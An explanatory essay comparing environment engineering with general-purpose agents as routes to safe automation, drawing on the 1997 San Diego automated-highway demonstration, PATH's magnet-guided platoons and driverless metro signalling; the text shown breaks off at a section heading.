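# Engineering the environment or building a general agent: two strategies for safe automation

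## Two ways to make automation safe: change the surroundings or improve the machine

Engineers have two broad ways of making automation safe. They can change the surroundings until the task is simple enough for a simple machine to do and for people to check, or they can leave the surroundings alone and build a machine that copes with them. A dishwasher takes the first approach. It works inside a closed box, with racks that hold the plates in place and a latch that keeps the water off while the door is open, and it never has to recognise a plate. A robot that washed up at an ordinary kitchen sink would have to find the plates, judge how dirty they are and keep its grip on a wet glass.

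The comparison between a dishwasher and a robot that washes dishes comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Scott Robbins (2019) describes how the robot might go wrong. It could scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, and it would be working in a room with people in it. Its job also isn't clearly defined. "Wash dishes" might include collecting dirty cups from around the house, sweeping up broken glass or telling someone that the soap is running out. A dishwasher's owner settles all of these questions while loading it by hand.

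The inside of a dishwasher is a *legible environment*, meaning surroundings that someone has altered so that a machine can read them reliably and people can check what it will do there. A robot that washes dishes at the sink is a *general agent*, a machine or program built to act in surroundings that nobody prepared for it. For either sort of machine, engineers can state an *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which they intend the system to work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that driving is easier on a freeway or in a traffic jam than on city streets. A company might therefore vouch for a car in one of those domains and require it to disengage in the others, in which case the car needs a dependable way to detect which domain it is in.

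*Verification* means showing, by proof, analysis or testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. Its strictest form, formal verification, is a mathematical proof about everything the system could do. *Coverage* is the share of the places or tasks people care about that an engineered environment reaches. Dishwashers do well on verification and less well on coverage, because they don't clear the table and people still have to wash cast-iron pans by hand.

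### Why prepared surroundings are easier to check

Suppose a machine's behaviour depends only on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a door is open or a tank is full. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and an engineer who tried one every second would finish in about 17 minutes. Thirty conditions make 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, combinations, which would take the same engineer 34 years. Each condition that the designers remove from the surroundings halves the number of cases. This example is simplified. Many combinations never occur, quantities like distance and speed take far more than two values, and a proof can cover a whole class of cases without trying any of them. But a proof relies on some regularity, which designers supply when they prepare the surroundings.

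Sensing also gets simpler. A camera may miss a stop sign because of mud or heavy fog, but Robbins notes that the car no longer has to recognise the sign if the road sends it a signal. When the situations are few and the sensing is simple, people can write down what they require. An engineer can test or prove a requirement such as "No water flows while the door is open", but nobody knows how to put "Don't damage anything the family values" in a form that a proof could use.

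Once a requirement is written down, engineers can list the ways a system could fail to meet it. In HAZOP, an established method, they go through a design and ask what happens if a given output is late, wrong or absent. That list is finite for a closed box but probably not for a city street. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over the victim and dragged them some yards along the street. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included such a case, and they add that odd cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers collect more of them.

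Running a machine in the open and counting its failures is an impractical way to show that it meets a very low failure rate. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about one in two. Airliners have to meet a rate of around one catastrophic failure in 10^9 flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about 10^9 hours of failure-free running, which would take one machine more than 110,000 years and a thousand machines more than a century.

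Knowing how a system is designed can reduce the testing it needs. If engineers have examined how the system works and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, then on the statistical argument that Bloomfield and Rushby set out, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more. A small first fleet might need assurance for 10^5 hours in its first year, which 10^4 hours of failure-free testing would provide. A first year without failures would then support a prediction for the next, when the fleet is larger. The argument assumes that the future resembles the past, which is more plausible in a place whose owner controls what enters it.

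Making traffic uniform can make it possible to prove that a control system is safe. *Case Study: Verified Distributed Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a model of a road on which every car runs adaptive cruise control. The model was inspired partly by California's PATH project, whose cars drove themselves in the 1997 automated-highway demonstration near San Diego. The researchers proved that their control model meets its main safety objective, which is to avoid collisions. Even with uniform traffic, this was hard because the proof had to cover both the physics of moving cars and the communication between them. The proof holds only for roads that match the model, so it does not cover a road with even one human driver, who might brake late or change lanes unpredictably.

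### Enveloping, and the people who have to adapt

Floridi calls reshaping the world to fit the abilities of machines *enveloping*. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, took the word from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. Enveloping used to happen in self-contained products such as the dishwasher, or behind factory walls. Floridi argued that it had since spread into daily life largely unnoticed, and that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because the machines had become intelligent. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, made the same point about car plants, where manufacturers build an artificial world around the robots instead of sending them out into the world to build cars.

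Both pieces rest partly on a low opinion of AI that is now out of date. A machine's surroundings alone can no longer explain its success. Floridi's worry about enveloping doesn't depend on that opinion, though. If machines work only in surroundings that suit them, people may end up adjusting to the machines because that is the best or even the only way to make things work. Floridi wanted designers to foresee these adjustments and reduce them, or at least accept them knowingly.

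In 2018 The Verge quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and a backer of self-driving cars, as saying that engineers need not solve the problem of a pedestrian on a pogo stick, since governments could ask people to be lawful and considerate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, said he did not believe Ng had said it. If governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, Brooks wrote, they could do so at once and save the 35,000 people a year who were dying on American roads, with no need for driverless cars. Brooks objected to putting the burden on pedestrians, not to altering the surroundings as such. He observed that driverless trains generally keep passengers behind glass walls and doors, which the railway pays for, and he expected that cities would confine self-driving cars to certain areas before they would accept poor safety on shared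 streets.

Robbins also raises the concern that people who cannot afford a driverless car might be left with crumbling roads while the money goes to infrastructure for those who can. Robbins concludes that an envelope may itself be unethical, and that we should find out what it would require before introducing the machine.

### What Robbins wants to know first

Floridi used enveloping to explain when robots succeed, and Robbins uses it to judge when they are acceptable. Many useful systems are opaque. For example, a program may classify moles as malignant or harmless better than a dermatologist does without giving a reason that a person could follow. Robbins thinks this opacity is tolerable if people know five other things.

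- **Training data.** Developers trained skin-cancer programs mostly on pictures of fair skin, and the programs do poorly on darker skin. A doctor needs to know that before using one.
- **Inputs.** These are the combined data from all the sensors. The mole program takes one picture. A driverless car merges many streams, in combinations without end.
- **Function.** What is the machine for? Without an answer nobody can say whether it works.
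- **Outputs.** These are the things it can actually do. A car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs are every turn, swerve and burst of acceleration.
- **Boundaries.** A robot vacuum cleaner has one floor of one home, which its owner can inspect for trouble. A robot that guided blind people around outdoors would have no such limit.

The items can partly substitute for each other. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can only output a legal move in Go, so it would be harmless even if someone fed it surveillance video from all over the world. Robbins concludes that when a machine's inputs are unpredictable, its outputs must be safe whatever the inputs are. Companies now run coding agents in sandboxes for the same reason. Driverless cars fail this test because their inputs are unlimited and their outputs can be fatal. Robbins accepts that if the envelope is too hard to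 build, using the machine is wrong.

This is a severe conclusion. Robbins reports Elon Musk's retort that critics of autonomous cars are "killing people" by delaying something that will save lives. Robbins's main answer, that enveloped AI leaves plenty of room for innovation, doesn't really address this. If an unenveloped car killed fewer people than human drivers do, not knowing its possible inputs would be a reason for caution, but it is hard to see why that would be enough to rule the car out. Robbins does concede that an enveloped machine may be useless or may do something no machine should do, and that someone could know all about it and still know little about its slower effects on society. General AI fails the test by definition, since "general" rules out a precise function and a fixed set of inputs. Robbins could set that case aside as remote in 2019, but it is now the ordinary one.

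### Codesign and regions of legibility

Robbins takes the machine as given and asks what to put around it. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on formal verification, proposes *codesign*, in which engineers design the machine and its surroundings together so that each makes the other simpler. Learning is usually pictured as a loop in which a system predicts, notices its errors and refines its model of the world. Over time, this loop tends to produce ever larger models, because the world is complicated and the model has to match it. In codesign, engineers also change the world after a period of learning, guided by what the model found difficult, so that the next model can be smaller. Chlipala suggests measuring progress by how few bits it takes to describe the world well enough to act in it. A small, well-structured description also makes logic-based methods useful again.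 These methods can offer guarantees but do badly where structure is missing.

He expects room to simplify because evolution did not select against organisms that were hard to understand, and many human systems grew in the same way, by small steps that each had to bring an immediate benefit. Much better layouts may exist that no series of small steps would reach. When website owners began to offer APIs, interfaces through which programs request defined operations, those programs no longer had to interpret pages laid out for people. Software itself may need similar simplification. Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, argue that most code is illegible because the text of a program does not correspond directly to the behaviour that a user observes. An AI model that edits such code can easily break something outside the intended change. They propose a new structural pattern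 for programs, meant to keep each change local and make clear what has changed.

Chlipala's recipe for what he calls a region of legibility has three steps:

1. Find a part of the economy in which machines can make all the decisions.
2. Design that region together with the agents that will occupy it, so that they can understand it at the lowest cost.
3. Build an interface to the rest of the world that states what service the region promises.

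His main example is a factory with no people in it. The machines there need no natural language and no rules for working safely beside humans. They may not need vision either, because everything moves along set paths with markers that are easy to detect. The owners specify mathematically what goods the factory must produce and what it must never do, such as let toxic fumes through the walls. Engineers then try to prove that the whole system meets this specification, so how the machines divide up the work no longer matters to anyone outside.

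Computer chips already work somewhat like this. The voltage in a wire can take any value across a range, but electrical engineers designed components whose voltages cluster at two extremes. They set a threshold between the extremes and called one side 0 and the other 1. Programmers can therefore ignore voltages, except during rare glitches, such as those caused by cosmic rays.

Chlipala contrasts his proposal with the older AI safety idea of keeping a powerful AI in a box. A box protects the world from the AI, while a region of legibility protects the AI from the world's complexity, which is what forces engineers to rely on opaque learned systems. The same wall could serve both purposes, but in practice an environment can serve one without the other. For example, a sealed computer full of messy human documents isn't legible, and a well-marked warehouse can be perfectly legible with its doors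 open.

The main objection is that this approach moves the difficulty to describing the environment accurately. A proof about a factory applies to the real factory only if the description it relies on is right. Bloomfield and Rushby, who do not object to formal methods, say that stating assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole engineering effort. Participants in an online discussion of *proveably safe self driving cars* wanted to rename the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and judge its progress by how far researchers reduce the assumptions.

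Chlipala grants much of this. If a light-bulb controller triggers a faulty actuator that starts a fire, no theorem about the controller helps. He replies that it is worth concentrating the effort on a system's outermost statements. When engineers verify a layered system from top to bottom, the proof exposes mistakes about how the inner layers fit together, so only the outermost statements can still be wrong. He also argues, in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), that those statements can be shorter than people fear, because they needn't list possible attacks. Suppose an internet service adds positive numbers, and its engineers have proved only that it always returns a positive number. If an attacker could insert and run code, they could make the service return zero. The proof rules that out, so no such attack is possible, even though the engineers never mentioned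 attacks.

The argument is correct within fairly tight limits. A service that answered seven to every request would satisfy the same specification, so the proof does not exclude an attacker who can only swap one positive number for another. Secrets can also leak through the timing of a program's replies if nobody thought to specify timing. Chlipala expects that a superintelligent system would have too much latitude for any concise specification, and he offers reassurance only about learned components that the top-level requirement doesn't depend on. Moving the difficulty to the boundary therefore helps when the boundary is much simpler than what lies behind it. That seems plausible for a factory that makes bolts, but less so for a household robot, whose boundary is more or less the whole household.

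### Guarding a learned component or trusting it

When engineers need a learned component, they can still choose how much to rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers train, test and adjust the component until they are willing to count its own good behaviour as evidence of safety. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, developers assume that the component may fail and surround it with *guards*. These are simpler parts, preferably of conventional design, that check what the component is about to do and override it when necessary.

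Guards work well when what they check is simple. For example, an AI system might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can locate the drone and turn it back at the edge, so nobody needs to understand the AI. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares its route with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own isolated track.

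On an open road, the guard can easily check a planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion, but the check depends on data about nearby cars and people, which usually comes from a learned system. If the data is wrong, so is the check. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", alternated between the two, and then changed to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. It never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have checked the car's planned manoeuvres against the same faulty data.

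A guard could avoid learned perception altogether, for instance by using plain radar to trigger emergency braking. Such guards are crude because they brake for things a car could safely drive over and address only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by borrowing the layered design of a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when readings drift, and a shutdown system acts as the last resort. Engineers assure only the shutdown system to the highest standard, and it rarely has to act. A car could have a learned driver, a separate learned system concerned only with safety, and a simple emergency brake behind both. They also suggest having several conventional guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions such as dense traffic or open highway, with a detector to choose among them.

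Other researchers are trying to make the learned part more predictable. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the "perception contracts" used by Sayan Mitra and colleagues. The researchers prove that a vehicle is safe if its neural network's errors stay within certain bounds, and then estimate statistically how often the network stays within those bounds. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the test conditions match those on the road.

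There is no sharp line between guarding and trusting, or between the two strategies for safe automation. Almost all real systems mix the two strategies. A driverless car that relies on lanes, signs and kerbs, for example, is using an environment that somebody else engineered to make traffic easier for human drivers to read. The mix often depends on ownership as much as on engineering. Chlipala's factory has one owner, who pays for the changes and collects the benefit. A carmaker can improve its car whenever it likes, but the road belongs to a public authority and is full of other people's vehicles.

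## Automated highways in the United States, from buried cables to the 1997 demonstration

American engineers have been trying to redesign the car and the road together since at least the 1950s. General Motors (GM) had shown an exhibit about driverless cars at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, and in the 1950s its researchers ran preliminary tests of cars with automatic steering and speed control. One GM car, the Firebird 2, followed a cable buried in the road. According to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review by a committee of outside experts, GM was mainly offering comfort, and pictured drivers reading the newspaper and drinking coffee while cruising down the new Interstates.

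Researchers took more interest in capacity in the 1960s, as roads filled up. In the late 1970s the federal Department of Transportation paid GM to find the best design for an automated highway that the country could build before the end of the century, but it ended the funding in 1980. For the next decade most of the attention went to partial aids, such as devices that warn the driver of an approaching collision. In a 1991 transport act, Congress ordered the department to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, aiming to have an automated road or test track operating by 1997. The department also wanted to have a single preferred design by 2002, already tested, that could guide construction for decades.

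A consortium of nine organisations began work on automated highways in October 1994. Its members included GM, Lockheed Martin, the construction firm Bechtel, California's transport department (Caltrans) and two university groups, PATH at Berkeley and a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon. The government planned to spend about $20 million a year for seven years, and the members were to cover at least a fifth of the total cost.

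### Trucks that followed a cable

Engineers were still using cable guidance in the 1990s. Operators at Westrack, a pavement test site in Nevada, needed heavy trucks to circle a 2.9-kilometre oval until they had worn down 26 kinds of asphalt. Driving in circles is boring, tiring and dangerous for people, so they automated four trucks, each pulling three trailers. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes the steering. The cable carried an audio-frequency signal, and coils under the front bumper sensed the truck's sideways distance from the cable. The designers installed two cables, two sets of coils and two windings on the steering motor, and they kept computers out of the critical control loop. The trucks covered more than 800,000 kilometres this way.

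The track didn't hold up as well as the steering. Where workers had laid the cable slightly out of line, the trucks swung from side to side at the same spot on every lap until they wore grooves in the pavement. Eventually the trucks became hard to control there, and the operators had to repave the section and replace the cable. Asphalt also flexes under a heavy load, so the passing trucks gradually dragged the cable through its conduit, used up the ten-inch loop of slack and snapped it.

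Human drivers wander a little within a lane, which spreads the wear on the road, while a machine that follows a line exactly concentrates the wear in one place. The line therefore has to be straighter, and the road needs more care. Westrack could meet these demands because the same people ran the trucks and the track. Thorpe and colleagues thought the system had worked admirably there but might not suit mass deployment.

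Another weakness mattered more for public roads. The cable gave the trucks no information about the road ahead, so they overshot the entrance and exit of every corner.

### How the magnets guided a car

PATH replaced the cable with a row of permanent magnets, which needed no power and had no long wire to snap. Each magnet was a cylinder about 2.5 centimetres across and 10 centimetres long. Workers surveyed the centre of the lane, drilled a hole for each magnet and sealed it in with epoxy. Each car measured the magnetic field with six magnetometers, three under the front bumper and three under the rear.

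Chan and Tan (2003) explain in *Evaluation of Magnetic Markers as a Position Reference System* how a car gets its position from these readings. Directly above a magnet, the vertical part of the field is strongest and the sideways part is zero. As the sensor moves to either side, the vertical part weakens and the sideways part grows, peaking about 15 centimetres out. The sideways part has opposite signs on the left and right of the magnet. The car's computer detects the peak in the vertical reading as the car passes a magnet, subtracts the background field and looks up the pair of readings in a table that gives the distance from the centre of the lane. A motor on the steering column then corrects the steering.

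Subtracting the background field is hard because the Earth's field changes with the car's position and heading. The computer has to keep estimating it, and a bad estimate can make the result completely wrong. Steel in bridges also disturbs the field, so PATH sometimes used stronger neodymium magnets there. Rain, snow and darkness did not affect the readings, and according to California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, the cars stayed within three inches of the centre of the lane.

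PATH dealt with the missing preview in two ways. Sensors at both ends of the car let the computer work out the car's angle to the lane and project its path forward. The magnets could also carry a message, because workers could install each one with its north or south pole facing up, which a computer could read as a 1 or a 0. Eight magnets in a row, for example, could carry any of 256 messages, and a car at 60 mph would read them in about a third of a second. *Coding Of Road Information For Automated Highways* describes how engineers used this kind of code on the demonstration road near San Diego to tell cars about features such as upcoming curves.

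The most reliable figure for the spacing of the magnets is four feet, or about 1.2 metres, which comes from PATH, the system's designer. It is consistent with the 1.0 to 1.2 metres that Chan and Tan, who were PATH researchers, give as the usual range for its projects. Thorpe and colleagues, who worked on a rival design, give 1.4 metres, and *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego*, in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, gives one metre.

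At that spacing, a mile of lane takes 1,341 magnets. Chan and Tan's illustrative budget allows a dollar for each magnet and $10,000 for installation. In Government Technology's *Where the Research Meets the Road*, a federal highway official put the cost of equipping a mile at under $10,000, when building a mile of new highway cost between $1 million and $100 million. The magnets were cheap, but neither estimate includes the cost of the lane itself, and PATH's cars needed a lane reserved for them.

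### Eight cars, 6.5 metres apart

PATH mainly aimed to fit more traffic into each lane. Its cars travelled in a *platoon*, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely under automatic control. In August 1997 eight Buick LeSabres drove in a platoon along 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, 6.5 metres apart at a cruising speed of 60 mph. They gave rides to more than a thousand visitors over three weeks.

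PATH estimated that a lane of eight-car platoons could carry about 4,300 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 for human drivers. Eight cars, each about 5 metres long, take up 40 metres. The seven gaps between them add 45.5 metres, and a safe gap before the next platoon adds 60 more. At 65 mph, about 5,700 cars an hour would pass a given point, and PATH reduced this by a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving.

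Each car measured the distance to the car in front by radar. It also received the speed and acceleration of that car and of the platoon's leader by radio, 50 times a second. With radar alone, a car could not have detected that the car in front was slowing until the gap began to shrink. With radio, all the cars could begin to respond as soon as the leader braked.

The controller had to prevent small errors from growing as they passed down the line. Suppose each car's spacing error were one and a half times that of the car in front. An error of 10 centimetres between the second and third cars would become 76 centimetres between the seventh and eighth, and a longer platoon would soon crash. Rajamani, Choi and colleagues (2000), in *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon*, therefore required *string stability*, which means that the ratio of each car's error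 to the error ahead of it must never exceed 1 at any frequency. With the damping at its standard setting, their rule for a car's acceleration *a* is:

a = (1 − C)·a₁ + C·a₀ − (2 − C)·ω·(v − v₁) − C·ω·(v − v₀) − ω²·e

Here *v* is the car's own speed, the subscript 1 marks the car directly in front and the subscript 0 marks the leader. The spacing error *e* is positive when the car is too close. *C* sets how much weight the leader gets, and ω sets how fast the controller reacts. The first two terms make the car copy what the cars ahead are doing. The others slow it if it is gaining on the car in front, going faster than the leader or too close. In the demonstration, the gaps stayed within 10 centimetres of their target while the cars were cruising and within 20 centimetres during manoeuvres.

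To get this precision, PATH had to adapt the cars as well as the road. The Buicks' automatic transmissions cut power to the wheels for about a second at each gear change, and the timing of the changes depended on the throttle. Several changes in quick succession could disrupt the spacing between cars. The engineers reprogrammed the transmissions to change gear at predictable, widely separated speeds.

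To leave the platoon, a car had to send a radio request to the lead car, which approved it only if every other car was following normally. The departing car and the one behind it then dropped back to a wider gap. After the lane change, the cars behind closed up. In San Diego the second car left the platoon, drove alone for a mile and rejoined at the back.

PATH argued that such short gaps could be safe because cars a short distance apart and moving at the same speed have no room to build up a large difference in speed before they touch. Suppose the car in front brakes harder than the one behind, by 5 metres per second per second. When they meet, their speeds differ by the square root of 2 × 5 × the gap, which is about 7 mph for a gap of one metre, 18 mph for 6.5 metres and 32 mph for 20 metres. A much longer gap usually gives the car behind time to stop, so the worst gaps are the ones in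 between, which are long enough for a hard crash but too short to avoid it.

By this calculation, the demonstration's gaps were already rather long for the argument to hold, though PATH expected to bring them below two metres. The calculation covers only the first contact between two cars. The Transportation Research Board's committee worried about crashes involving many vehicles, and thought these might require the kind of safety management used in aviation. In the consortium's own computer models, automated cars that communicated but kept further apart collided less often than platooned cars at most traffic levels, though platooned cars had fewer high-speed collisions. When both the number and speed of collisions were counted, platoons were safest only above about 3,500 vehicles per lane per hour.

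PATH had also planned for equipment failures. If the radio failed, the cars widened some gaps to as much as 15 metres. Losing messages from the car in front could also indicate that something had gone wrong there. If a brake or throttle actuator failed, the system prompted the driver to intervene. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, which locked drivers out of the controls because, as Thorpe and colleagues explain, human reflexes were too slow for such short gaps.

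### Carnegie Mellon's free agents

At the same event, Carnegie Mellon showed five vehicles that it called free agents: two sedans, two city buses and a minivan. They didn't use the magnets. A camera behind the mirror filmed the road, and software called RALPH converted the picture to a view from above. It then tried different curves and chose the one along which the edges looked sharpest. RALPH could therefore follow any visible feature that ran parallel to the road, including pavement joints, the edge of the shoulder and the raised dots that California used in place of painted lines. Radar tracked the vehicles ahead, and other sensors watched the sides and rear.

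The sedans kept a gap of about a second and a half, or 37 metres at 55 mph, so ordinary cruise control could handle the throttle. One sedan detected an orange construction barrel and moved over to avoid it. It also radioed the barrel's position to the vehicles behind, so even these free agents benefited from communication, changing lanes before their own sensors had detected the barrel.

Thorpe and colleagues set out how the two designs differed:

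| Design choice | PATH's platoon | Carnegie Mellon's free agents |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Keep them out with barriers and load inspections | Detect them and steer round or stop |
| Driver | Locked out until the car has left the platoon and the lane | Can take over at any time, as with cruise control |
| Grouping | Close platoons | Separate vehicles |
| Lanes | Reserved for automated vehicles | Shared with human drivers |
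| Deployment | Revolutionary: the lane must come first | Evolutionary: one vehicle at a time |

Most of PATH's choices follow from the short gap. Drivers can't react in time at 6.5 metres, so they have to give up control. A long platoon blocks the lane for anyone trying to merge, so human drivers probably have to stay out. Once the lane is closed to them, barriers can also keep out most debris and animals, and the cars can manage with less sensing. Carnegie Mellon started with a long gap and could leave the road as it was, but its cars then had to recognise whatever turned up on it.

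The free agents were closer to general agents than the Buicks were, though highways are still an easy place to drive. The demonstration made the driving easier still. The lanes were closed to ordinary midday traffic, concrete barriers separated them from the rest of the Interstate, and the "mixed traffic" was mainly Carnegie Mellon's own minivan, driven by a person. One sedan had to stop because the next lane was full, but the traffic in that lane was simulated.

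The event also provided little evidence about safety. Thorpe and colleagues count just under 8,000 automated miles for all the demonstrations on the Interstate, including dress rehearsals. American drivers at the time averaged about 59 million miles per death, more than 7,000 times as far.

The demonstration allowed a rough comparison of the sensing methods. Jim Rillings, the consortium's programme manager, told Government Technology that almost everything had worked well, to the team's surprise, but that vision, at its stage of development then, was not as reliable as methods such as magnetic markers. His comparison is useful evidence because he had seen both methods running on the same road and his consortium included the developers of both.

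Thorpe and colleagues thought the better design depended on where it would be used. Berkeley is in the crowded San Francisco Bay Area, where many freeways have at least three lanes in each direction and dedicating one to platoons might be worthwhile. Around Pittsburgh, few miles of expressway were congested, and safety was the stronger selling point. Only 100,000 of the roughly 4 million miles of road in the United States were limited-access highways, and the rest were not going to get magnets and barriers.

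Coverage therefore depended on which problem people wanted to solve. Urban Interstates carried nearly 15 per cent of the country's motor travel, and more than 45 per cent of them carried more traffic than they were designed for, so automating them made sense as a way to reduce congestion. But only 5 per cent of the country's fatal crashes happened on them. Early studies for the programme had estimated that automation would cut crashes on urban Interstates by between 26 and 85 per cent. If fatal crashes fell by the same proportions, which is a large assumption, the national total would fall by between 1 and 4 per cent. It could fall further if the automated lanes drew traffic away from more dangerous roads.

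### Why the programme ended

The Department of Transportation had begun to lose interest before the demonstration. In late 1996 it started planning a different programme, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which would help companies bring collision warnings and similar aids to market within a decade. It told the consortium of the change in the spring of 1997. The 1991 act then expired, Congress extended it only temporarily, and research money ran short. In December 1997 the department announced that it would withdraw all its funding by the following September.

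The Transportation Research Board's committee, which was already reviewing the programme at the department's request, agreed with the decision. It did not examine the technologies in detail, so its report is better evidence about the institutions than about the engineering.

Much of the trouble came from the reserved lanes. In the consortium's models, platoons in these lanes could carry up to five times as much traffic as human drivers, while mixing automated cars with ordinary ones increased capacity little. But state and local officials doubted they could pay for such lanes or defend them politically. The consortium estimated that the lanes would cost about as much as carpool lanes, and they would need their own entrances and exits. Many motorists might not be able to afford a car equipped to use the lanes. Environmentalists and planners worried that faster roads would encourage more driving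 and push cities outwards.

Liability was another obstacle. In most lawsuits over car crashes, motorists or their insurers sue each other, because driver error causes most crashes. If a computer is driving, they may instead sue the carmaker or whoever built and runs the road. Carmakers, their suppliers and insurers told the consortium that nobody had studied this problem well enough to justify optimism about an early launch.

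The department had also asked the consortium both to judge automated highways objectively and to build enthusiasm for them, and these jobs conflicted. The committee found that the consortium's reports tended to stress whatever favoured early deployment. The consortium reported that experts at a workshop had expected little effect on land use, but the committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. The consortium also kept the mixed-traffic design on its list after its own models had shown little benefit, because officials disliked the alternative. At a 1996 workshop meant to narrow down the designs, participants preferred to discuss whether automated highways were worth having.

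The consortium could not easily change course in response, because it made its major decisions by consensus and its membership and budget shares were fixed. Federal money fell short in two of its first three years. The demonstration took about 15 per cent of its spending over the whole period and much of its attention in the final year. When the department changed its priorities, the consortium was busy preparing for the San Diego demonstration and adjusted slowly. The committee thought, however, that better management would not have saved the plan, because seven years was too little time to choose a system that would affect so many people.

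### Did smarter cars win?

People sometimes describe this history as a contest that infrastructure lost to smarter cars, and they are partly right. The aids that the department turned to, such as adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings, are mostly built into the vehicle, so a carmaker can sell them one car at a time without waiting for a specially equipped lane. Twenty years after the demonstration, Malcolm Dougherty, the director of Caltrans, told LAist that "we can't put magnets in the pavement everywhere" and that modern cars follow the lane lines with cameras instead.

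The programme manager said the magnets were more reliable in 1997 than the technology in smarter cars. The department replaced the automated highway with aids that left a person driving, rather than with an automated car. Public robotaxi services were about two decades away. The committee rejected the early selection of any fully automated system, including cars that would drive themselves in ordinary traffic with no help from the road. Those cars would also have faced problems with liability, the conflict between promoting and evaluating, and the short timetable.

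The committee still urged the department to keep studying how vehicles could cooperate with each other and with infrastructure, an idea that governments later pursued with roadside radio. The idea of a reserved lane has also returned. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Existing Transportation System on the I-15 Expressway in San Diego* (2021), Caltrans commissioned a study of turning a concrete median on Interstate 15 into a nine-foot lane for automated vehicles only.

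A better explanation is that the automated highway needed too many people to commit at once. Drivers had no reason to buy an equipped car until there were lanes for it, and states had no reason to build the lanes until enough drivers had the cars. Camera-based systems avoided this problem partly because road authorities had already painted lane lines for human drivers.

State transport departments did find a use for the magnets, because they ran both the ploughs and the highways. In the winters of 1998–99 and 1999–2000, Caltrans and ADOT, Arizona's transport department, tested a snowplough that used magnets in the road to show its driver where the lane was. Snow hides painted lines from people and cameras, and a state can limit the magnets to the stretches where its plough drivers need them.

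## Driverless metros and other vehicles on fixed tracks

A metro train runs on a route that no other traffic uses, and American states were reluctant to reserve such routes for automated cars. The same body often controls the trains, track, signals and stations, so it can change them together. The first driverless metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981. When the world's automated metro lines had passed 1,000 kilometres in total, the trade publication Railway Technology reported that no city with an automated line had gone back to a conventional one.

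Railway engineers sort trains into grades of automation, from GoA0 to GoA4. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, sets out who does what at each grade in its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

| Grade | What the technical system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Controls the points, which switch trains between tracks | Everything else, with the driver proceeding by sight |
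| GoA1 | Also secures the route and keeps trains apart | A driver controls the train, with partial supervision of its speed |
| GoA2 | Also ensures a safe speed | A driver watches the track, sees to the doors and handles emergencies |
| GoA3 | Also drives the train and prevents collisions with obstacles and people | An attendant on board handles emergencies and may work the doors |
| GoA4 | Also works the doors, puts trains into service and monitors their condition | Control-room staff may help with emergencies, but nobody needs to be on board |

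Drivers also do useful things that may not be in their job description, such as noticing damaged track or severe weather. The regulator expects a GoA4 railway to do these things by other means, at least as well as a driver would.

### How far a train may go

The track fixes a train's path, so the system only has to decide how fast and how far the train may go. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 1 metre per second per second. It takes 20 seconds to stop and averages 10 metres per second while braking, so it needs 200 metres. If the brakes take two seconds to respond, the train travels another 40 metres before it starts to slow, for a total of 240 metres.

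For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a braking rate *b*, the train can stop in time if:

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ d

Here *d* is the distance to the first place the train must not pass, such as the rear of the train ahead or a set of points that hasn't locked. A computer can check this several times a second and apply the emergency brake before the margin runs out. It can also rearrange the rule to find the highest safe speed:

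v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − b·t

The maximum safe speed is 20 metres per second with 240 metres of clear track ahead, and about 12.3 metres per second with 100 metres. Real systems also have to allow for slopes, errors in the measured position and brakes that are weaker than usual.

This rule is cautious because it measures *d* to where the train ahead is now, as if that train could stop instantly. PATH's cars could not have driven 6.5 metres apart under this rule. Metros can run with long gaps because each train carries hundreds of people. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* reports that Paris Métro line 14 opened in 1998 with trains as little as 85 seconds apart. At their average speed of 40 km/h, that is about 940 metres. The line could still carry 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction. PATH's estimated 4,300 cars an hour would have needed nearly six people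 in each car to match it.

### Keeping other things off the track

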